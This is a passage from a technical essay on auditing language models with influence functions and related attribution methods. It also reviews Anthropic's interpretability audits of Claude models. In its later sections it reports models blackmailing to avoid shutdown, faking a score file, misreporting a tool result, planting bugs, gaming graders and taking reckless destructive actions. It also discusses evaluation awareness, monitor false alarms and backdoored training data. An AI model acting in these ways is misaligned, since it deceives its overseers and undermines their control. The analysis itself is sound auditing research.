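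A small average divergence on ordinary text is also weak evidence that refusals are unchanged. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) notes that safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights. The auditor should therefore rerun the safety tests on the version users will receive.

### Fine-tuning: predicted and measured

Researchers know Δ for fine-tuning only after training, so in most experiments they compare the predicted and actual effects of an update they already have. The effects of single small updates are fairly predictable. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) updated Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 factual statements and found that first-order predictions of the change in a logit were accurate for step sizes up to 0.01 but broke down at 0.1. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found a strong correlation between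 predicted and exact changes for single steps of two common preference-training methods. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports negligible first-order errors for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but only close to the pretrained weights and on two simple tasks.

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *ASCENT* (2026), a method that adjusts a model's weights to improve both safety and usefulness. The paper predicts how small weight changes will affect safety, then applies them and tests the model on harmful requests not used to compute the gradients. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in safety was 0.92 when one model judged the replies and 0.84 when another did. The predicted direction was right more than 90% of the time. Agreement was weaker when the weight changes were twice as large. A high correlation also does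 not show that the predicted sizes were right.

A complete fine-tuning run moves the weights much further. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters on computer code and measured how much their loss on ordinary text rose. The second-order estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and less accurate at higher rates and after longer pretraining. An overestimate is safer for an auditor than an underestimate, but auditors can't count on the estimate being too high, since most of the large errors on quantised models were underestimates.

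Watts and colleagues also gave OLMo-2-1B a final stage of pretraining designed to lower its curvature. This version averaged 42.9 on benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a version with ordinary training, but it lost 40% less performance under 4-bit quantisation and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. Two models can therefore look equally capable in an audit and respond quite differently to the same later change. After fine-tuning on music data, however, the new version forgot no less than the ordinary one.

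Sensitivities also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the Fisher matrix shifts during fine-tuning, so that directions with no effect on safety at the start can become harmful later. In the two-unit network, for example, if fine-tuning on other examples raises the constant inside h2 from −3 to −1, the unit switches on at (1, 1), and the gradients for the weights from the inputs into h2 rise from 0 to 5. A developer who froze only the weights that looked important before fine-tuning would have left these weights free to change. To catch such shifts, the auditor needs to recompute the gradients at several checkpoints during fine-tuning.

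## Tracing behaviour to training data, checked by retraining

An auditor who has the training data can investigate which examples influenced a model's weights. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a full training run for every example. Influence functions instead use derivatives of the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example. Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

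### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the weights w that minimise the average loss over N examples. We now add a small extra weight ε to the loss L(z) of one example, z. Let Δ be the resulting change in w and H the Hessian of the average loss. The gradient of the average loss was zero at the old minimum, so after the move it is approximately HΔ. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

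HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

The inner product with the gradient of the metric f gives the change in f:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so ε = −1/N removes z, and ε = 1/N adds a second copy.

We can test the formula on a model with one weight w and the loss ½(w − z)² for each number z. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best w is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. With ε = −1/4, the predicted change in w from removing 10 is −(−1/4) × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

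The predicted change is too small because removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, but the formula uses the original curvature. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct −2. With a million examples, removing one hardly changes the curvature, but removing a large group changes it noticeably. If we remove half the numbers in this model, the formula underestimates the change by a factor of two.

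The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data constraining some weights more than others. Suppose the curvature is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, and the metric's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Ignoring signs, a plain dot product scores A at 3 and B at 1. With the inverse Hessian, A scores 0.3 and B scores 10.

### What the estimate means for a real network

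The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Developers usually stop training earlier, so the gradient is not zero, and further training would move the weights even if the data stayed the same. Many weight settings also fit the data equally well, since rescalings like the earlier one of h1 leave the output unchanged. At a minimum, the loss has no curvature along such a direction, so H has no inverse. Where the curvature is negative, the formula gets the direction wrong. If H = −0.5 and an example's gradient is 1, upweighting that example by ε moves w by +2ε, which raises the example's loss.

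Practical methods therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for standard language models and never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that this changes what the estimate measures. The influence score approximates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished weights to fit the example better or worse, rather than the effect of retraining without it. The adjustment includes one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the weights. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss major events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. An example that led the model to learn one mechanism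 instead of another early on could still get a low score.

### Making the estimate affordable

For a model with 70 billion weights, G has 70 billion rows and 70 billion columns. Older methods often need thousands of small steps to solve for G⁻¹∇f, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such solvers gave no usable estimates within a practical time.

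Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately. For one token, the derivative with respect to a weight is the activation a that enters it times the derivative s with respect to the output it feeds. The simpler K-FAC method assumes that a and s are independent, so it can average the products of activations in one matrix and the products of derivatives in another. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs has 235 million weights, so its part of G has 5.5 × 10^16 entries. The two K-FAC matrices have 67 million and 822 million entries.

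The independence assumption can cause large errors. Suppose a weight has a = 1 and s = 3 on one token, and a = 3 and s = 1 on another. The average of (as)² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of a² and s², which are both 5, and gets 25. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from complete gradients, which gives 9 here.

The auditor then computes G⁻¹∇f once for each behaviour under study (a query) and takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. To reduce this computation, Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses text with a related meaning but different words. They also tried computing each training gradient once and comparing it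 with many queries at the same time.

Projection makes the training gradients small enough to store and reuse. The auditor multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix to get a vector with far fewer entries. Dot products between these vectors approximate those between the original gradients. Reducing 70 billion numbers to 10,000 cuts storage from 280 gigabytes per example to 40 kilobytes. The typical error is then about 1% of the product of the two gradients' norms, so very weak influences can't be distinguished from noise.

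Tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data requires accounting for both stages of training. Bao and colleagues derive a formula for this with two inverse curvature matrices, one for each stage. It traced facts to their sources better than the single-stage formula, but it assumes that fine-tuning left the weights close to their pretrained values.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

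Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, though only to the weights of the MLP blocks. For most results, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens. At 6N operations per token, scanning 10 million sequences takes about 1.6 × 10^21 operations on the largest model, or roughly 1,100 hours on the hardware assumed earlier, but many queries can share one scan.

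One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the top sequence came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. From this and similar cases, Grosse and colleagues suggest that role-playing replies come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The lists identify related text but don't show how the model uses what it learned from it, so they are only indirect evidence. The replies also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so the scores concern how a model could come to produce such a reply, not why the assistant gave it.

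Influence was spread over many training sequences. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted, no sequence reached an influence of 1, the level at which one more copy would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. An auditor is therefore unlikely to find a single document that explains a reply. Sequences had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

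Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the small adjustment described above, which they computed directly for several small networks and approximated for the 810-million-parameter model. The EK-FAC scores matched the adjustment about as well as scores from a much slower iterative method, and better than plain dot products between gradients. This supports their approximation of G, but only retraining can show whether the model would have behaved differently without the sequences.

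### Do the top examples contain what the model learned?

Early comparisons with retraining found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks, and Grosse and colleagues cite four such studies from 2021 to 2023. Bae and colleagues attributed most of the error to incomplete training and the lack of a unique minimum.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which data had taught a model what. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentence that contained a chosen property. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). Filtering lowered accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. They then kept the test questions that only the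 model trained on all the data got right and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the property.

With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten results had the property for sentences such as "There are few cars". This fell to at most 51% for negation and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% with one training corpus and 26% with another. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity without curvature correction was consistently the weakest method. But a keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time, so an auditor should include one for comparison.

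A sentence without the property may still be a correct result, because the model may learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This pattern may partly reflect how the model learned. When the researchers retrained the model without the sentences that supported a fact, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the model could often get the answer from other text.

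To get these scores, the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on a wrong answer that differed only in the property. Auditors may not have such a wrong answer, and without it the rankings for negation and reflexives were inadequate. The study also retrained models without the property, not without the top-ranked sentences, so it tests whether those sentences are relevant but not whether deleting them would change the model.

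### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the rankings more directly by changing training examples and retraining. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted those examples, counted them twice or rewrote their responses. They applied the same changes to random examples and kept the order of the data fixed.

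Influence functions predict the effect of deleting or repeating training examples, but doing so had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the number of repetitions did not help. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. The model abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer and less often when they answered, and both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

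The researchers repeated the experiment for refusal of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
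| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting examples twice had the opposite of the predicted effect at both ends of the ranking. Rewriting responses to comply caused large falls in the score, and the largest came from rewriting examples that supposedly strengthened refusal. But rewriting random examples also lowered the score by a quarter. On another set of harmful requests, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.346 after rewriting random examples and to 0.334 after rewriting the selected ones, so the ranking added little there.

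Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples with leverage over a behaviour, even though reweighting does not reveal it. This is useful to a developer who wants to change the behaviour, but an auditor who wants to know what caused it should rely more on the deletion results, because a rewritten response teaches the model something that the original data did not. Deleting 2.5% of the data may have little effect because other examples teach the same thing. In that case, the ranking could be correct for each example and still fail to predict the effect of removing the group.

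### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Removing a few examples can have a smaller effect than this variation. Suppose the rate of harmful replies varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and removing some examples lowers it by 0.5 points on average. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would need 32 runs with the examples and 32 without. Luo and colleagues removed one source of variation by fixing the data order. Sindlinger and colleagues had the computing budget for only one random seed.

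One response is to predict the effect on the average of many models instead of a single one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do this for a collection of models close to the finished one. They keep training the model with added random noise and a pull back towards its final weights, and record the losses at many points along the way. The influence of an example on a metric is then

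influence = −covariance(loss on the example, metric)

If the metric tends to rise when the loss on an example falls, the example has a positive influence. Estimating influence this way does not require a Hessian. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/4. The covariance between w and the loss on the number 10 is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5. The influence is 1.5, so removing the 10 should change w by −1.5, as the classical formula also predicts. The two estimates can differ when the loss is not quadratic, because the sampled weights also reflect higher-order curvature.

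Kreer and colleagues trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, and correlated the predicted losses with the actual ones. Their Bayesian method matched EK-FAC, and both did better than two simpler gradient methods. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights of language models. It was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for the largest language models in their timing tests, but they did not check its accuracy on those models by retraining. EK-FAC needs less computation per query when there are many queries, because it estimates the curvature only once.

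The sampled models are all variations on one finished model, so they may provide little evidence about an independent training run that ended up with a different mechanism for the same behaviour.

### Finding planted harmful data

Auditors may want to search fine-tuning data for examples that introduced a fault. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method for doing this that uses gradients with respect to activations instead of weights. For each training example, RepT concatenates the activation at the last token of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. It then uses cosine similarity to compare this vector with one built the same way for the harmful output. Each example needs only one backward pass, and its vector is short enough to store.

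The study fine-tuned three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary data mixed with a small number of harmful or backdoored examples. A backdoored example teaches the model to misbehave when a trigger appears. For each method, the table gives the share of its 100 highest-ranked examples that were planted, as a range over the three models. LESS compares weight gradients, with an adjustment for the optimiser used in training.

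| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 6% to 23% | 3% to 5% |
| LESS | 43% to 56% | 5% to 10% |
| RepT | 98% to 100% | 100% |

The difference is very large, but planted examples are an easy target for a method based on similarity. They share a purpose, and the backdoored ones also share a trigger, so their activations probably resemble each other regardless of the gradients. The measure also depends on the planted examples having caused the fault, which is reasonable to assume here because the same models almost never responded to the trigger after fine-tuning on clean data. In ordinary data, the examples most similar to a faulty output may not be the ones that caused it. Like latent attribution, RepT also requires an output that shows the fault, so an auditor tracing a backdoor must already have found the trigger.

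### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refuses many harmful requests but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The fault appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that teaches the model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. The developers had published the intermediate models and all 378,341 response pairs, so researchers could repeat this stage with altered data.

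The method uses activations, not gradients. It runs both responses in a preference pair through the model from before DPO and subtracts the rejected response's average activation from the preferred response's. The resulting vector is the direction in which the pair should push the model. To get a vector for the fault, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that showed the behaviour, subtracted the activations for the earlier model's response from those for the later model's, and averaged the results. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's vector and the fault vector.

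They had also used these vectors to discover the fault. They grouped a random sample of prompts and training pairs by similarity, without specifying a behaviour to look for. One group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, and training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Another language model had graded the responses and had apparently scored the harmful ones higher. A person still had to read the groups and recognise the problem.

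To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%, to 2.9%. Switching their preferred and rejected responses cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Both changes reduced the rate more than the same changes to pairs chosen by LESS or by a language model judge. Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

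The removal result is strong evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the fault, since it comes from real training data and an actual retraining run. Switching, like rewriting, is weaker evidence about the cause because it adds training in the opposite direction. The comparison with gradients covers one behaviour and one gradient method, which was not EK-FAC. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs.

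The method failed on another behaviour, sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing even 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. The paper suggests that sycophancy comes from many examples that each contribute a little, rather than from a limited set. That would fit the wide spread of influence that Grosse and colleagues found, but the test used a different version of the method. It measured each model's response with that model's own activations, whereas Xiao and Aranguri had found that using the earlier model's activations for both responses worked better. Repeating the test with their version would help show whether the method missed the responsible pairs or no small set of them existed.

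## Use in audits of production models

Nobody has a list of a newly released model's faults to check an audit's findings against. Anthropic has still applied several gradient-based methods to its Claude models, and it describes the results in research papers and in system cards, the reports that accompany each new model.

### A blackmail test that the model recognised

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an email assistant learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The test measures how often the model blackmails the executive. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, earlier Claude models sometimes did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does.

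In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt containing emails about an affair and a shutdown announcement, and used the J-lens to read its activations before it had written anything. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails, "threat" and "survival" at the announcement, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The last two words suggest that the model had recognised the scenario as staged.

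To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions of 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", at every token in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| Result | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
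| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the runs were independent, such a large difference in blackmail would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But runs of the same prompt resemble each other, and six prompts are too few to estimate a rate for other situations. Finding no attempts in 180 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

The researchers report comparing the altered model only with the unmodified one, and they describe no control in which they removed 28 unrelated words instead. Removing directions at every token might disturb the model's judgement in general, which such a control would help to rule out. The list also contains fragments such as "fals" and "sham", so the removal may have weakened the idea of falsehood along with the idea of a test. The experiment is good evidence that the removed directions affect blackmail in this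 scenario, but weaker evidence that suspicion of a test had prevented it.

In the large majority of the altered runs, the model still declined to commit blackmail, usually on the grounds that it was wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model's good behaviour does not come only from a suspicion that it is being tested.

Even so, the result matters for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who cites the zero in such an argument also needs to show that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. The experiment casts doubt on whether Sonnet 4.5 does, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

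### Two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead of improving the system. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The researchers think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

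An auditor would have seen the edit by reading the transcript, without using the J-lens. The readout adds a possible motive, but the researchers did not remove "realistic" to see whether the model would then choose less plausible numbers.

In another transcript, a tool returned a wrong answer and the model replaced it with the correct one without saying so. "Secret" appeared in the readout immediately after the tool's output. "Hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private.

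Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 uses an attribution graph, which traces the steps from a prompt to an output, to examine a case in which the model misreported a tool's result. The tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers had suspected that the model intended to deceive because sparse autoencoder (SAE) features related to bugs and deception were active.

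The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. One route ran from the tool's output and promoted 492. Another route had more influence and promoted 491. It ran from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool.

Features related to deception became active after the model had written 491. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the model substituted the number without intending to deceive, but afterwards recognised that its report was misleading.

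Here a gradient-based method changed the interpretation of a real incident, since the SAE features alone suggested deliberate deception. The graph explains why the model wrote 491 instead of 492, but not why it said that the number came from the tool, which was the misleading part. Anthropic's account also includes no intervention. An auditor could suppress the features for the precomputed answer and check whether the model then writes 492.

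### False alarms

In these audits, the word "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read the staged blackmail scenario, when Opus 4.5 read search results that an automated auditor had made up, and when Opus 4.6 decided to plant a bug in some code and present it as a discovery. In the first two cases, the word apparently referred to material someone else had made up, and only in the last to the model's own deception. Opus 4.5 later reported invented research progress, but "fake" appeared at the search results. A monitor that raised an alarm at every "fake" would confuse models that detect deception with models that deceive.

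Case studies can't show how often such an alarm would be wrong, because researchers choose cases that are interesting. Gurnee and colleagues provide some broader evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They score it as the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

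The J-lens score was compared with the results of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into descriptions for another language model to grade. Of about 94,000 points where Opus 4.6 was about to reply, the NLA method flagged 198 as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. In a sample, a flagged point had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one 85% of the time.

The score is far better than guessing, but flagged points are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If the scores of the flagged points and the others follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged points (about 158) would also catch 26% of the others (about 24,000). An investigator would have to check roughly 150 false alarms for every match. Gurnee and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept and expect that more words and a filtering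 step would improve it.

When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, the average score fell, as it should, on all eleven sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. However, only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations from real use inside the company, so a low score is weak evidence that a model mistakes a test for real use.

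None of these comparisons has an independent standard. In one, an automated investigator used J-lens readouts to judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. On four transcripts it did about as well as an investigator with NLA descriptions. On a reward-hacking transcript it scored 4.5 out of 10, against 10.0 with the NLA. But the reference answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, so an investigator could lose marks for disagreeing with an NLA's mistake.

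### What the Opus 4.6 assessment rested on

Most of the internal evidence in the Opus 4.6 system card did not come from gradients. The table lists the main questions Anthropic investigated and whether each method required derivatives of Opus 4.6 itself. Training an SAE also uses gradients, but these are derivatives with respect to the SAE's own weights.

| Question | Internal evidence | Derivatives of the model |
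|---|---|---|
| Why did it misreport a tool's result? | Attribution graph, SAE features, activation oracle | Yes, for the graph |
| Why did an early version answer an English prompt in Russian? | Activation oracle, SAE feature | No |
| Why did it refuse to help with some safety research? | SAE features | No |
| When did it suspect a test during training? | SAE features | No |
| Does it behave better when it suspects a test? | Steering | No |
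| What changed during the later stages of training? | SAE features | No |

The steering test addressed the same question as the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. Anthropic recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, and suppressed that direction while the model ran. It did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, to measure the effect of steering itself.

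Suppressing one of the directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Suppressing the irrelevant directions had much smaller effects. In the blackmail test, however, misaligned behaviour stayed close to zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

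After steering, the model almost never mentioned being tested, but the activation oracle still detected signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The steering may therefore not have convinced the model that the scenario was real, so the results don't establish that Opus 4.6 would not blackmail anyone in a real situation.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests.

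These findings were supporting evidence in the release decision. Anthropic chose the safety standard for Opus 4.6 mainly by testing for dangerous capabilities. Its separate alignment assessment combined evidence from the model's internals with automated audits, reviews of training transcripts and reports from trial use. The company cites its interpretability work as one of several reasons to believe that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems. The steering results are directly relevant to that belief, but the attribution graph explained only one type of error, and removing it from the assessment would probably not have changed the conclusion that the risk of serious sabotage was low.

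### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to use activations and steering in later assessments. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods applied to Claude Mythos Preview, describes directions that represent emotions. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them less so. The researchers found these directions by comparing activations on stories about characters with different emotions, a method that requires no derivatives.

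When Anthropic repeated its evaluation-awareness test on Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness increased deception modestly, but slightly more than in earlier models. On Claude Opus 4.8, one of the irrelevant control directions reduced mentions of testing about as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. A drop in such mentions may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than suppressing its awareness of being tested. This makes the missing control in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment more important.

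Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 4.8 was trying to exploit the grader during training. Its activations suggested this in about 0.5% of sampled episodes, while its written reasoning showed comparable behaviour in about 0.1%. The activations may have revealed reasoning that the model did not write down, produced false alarms, or both. Anthropic considers some of the additional cases harmless. Without known examples of hidden exploitation, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

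Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless rates the alignment risk as "very low", because the rating also depends on how much harm the model could do and how often it misbehaves.

An audit can rely heavily on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not extend the company's most advanced capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Claude Fable 5 had a very low alignment risk, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on comparison is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any weakness in the earlier evidence carries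 over. If the tools missed a fault in the first model, they may miss it again in the second, and the comparison would then show no new problem.

### Developers assessing their own models

Anthropic chose the transcripts, built the tools and interpreted the results in all these cases. Claude models also did much of the work. For the Opus 4.6 assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and rated several hundred thousand training transcripts and graded the descriptions from the activation oracle, which was a fine-tuned early version of Opus 4.6. Models from one family may miss the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent auditors.

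Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 for an overall opinion of Opus 4.6 and found the answer largely fair, but it does not consider Claude a trustworthy independent authority on such questions. It also warns that a model could underperform on purpose in ways too subtle for Anthropic's tests to detect, and that its tools for checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful remain limited.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. These judgements are compatible because a process can give the right answer for a model with a comfortable safety margin and still be too weak for a more capable one.

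The UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic describes both sets of tests as behavioural assessments. They provide an outside check on the model's behaviour, but they can't confirm Anthropic's explanations for it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used latent attribution to find the causes of known faults, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how accurate attribution patching is. Both studies tested methods on behaviours chosen in advance, so neither is comparable to a release assessment, in which the developer has to decide whether an unfamiliar model is safe enough.

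### Outside access to gradients

An outside auditor would need different kinds of access to repeat each of these analyses:

- Building a J-lens requires backward passes through the model on a set of texts. Reading activations with a finished lens requires only the activations, the lens matrices and the model's last steps.
- Removing words from a readout requires permission to change activations while the model writes. The directions come from the lens, so the removal itself needs no new gradients.
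- An attribution graph requires trained replacement modules and new backward passes for every prompt.

A developer could build a J-lens and let auditors use it without giving them gradients. The auditors would depend on the developer's matrices. They could test a matrix by slightly changing an activation in many texts, measuring the average effect on the final layer and comparing it with the matrix's prediction. This takes only forward passes, but the developer must let the auditors change activations.

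Outside researchers can't use the published J-lens code to check the findings about Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6, because these models' weights are private. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. The de facto white-box access they describe would let auditors run backward passes themselves.

Signatories to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give evaluators adequate access to their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator can work inside a company and still have only query access, so an access agreement should state whether it covers gradients and changes to activations.

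The choice of transcripts matters as much as the technical access. If Anthropic had given an outside auditor only the score-file transcript, the auditor could have confirmed that "manipulation" appeared in it but could not have measured how often the word appears in harmless transcripts. To estimate that rate, the auditor would need to draw a random sample from all the transcripts, choose the words or features of interest before reading the sample, and publish the failures along with the successes.
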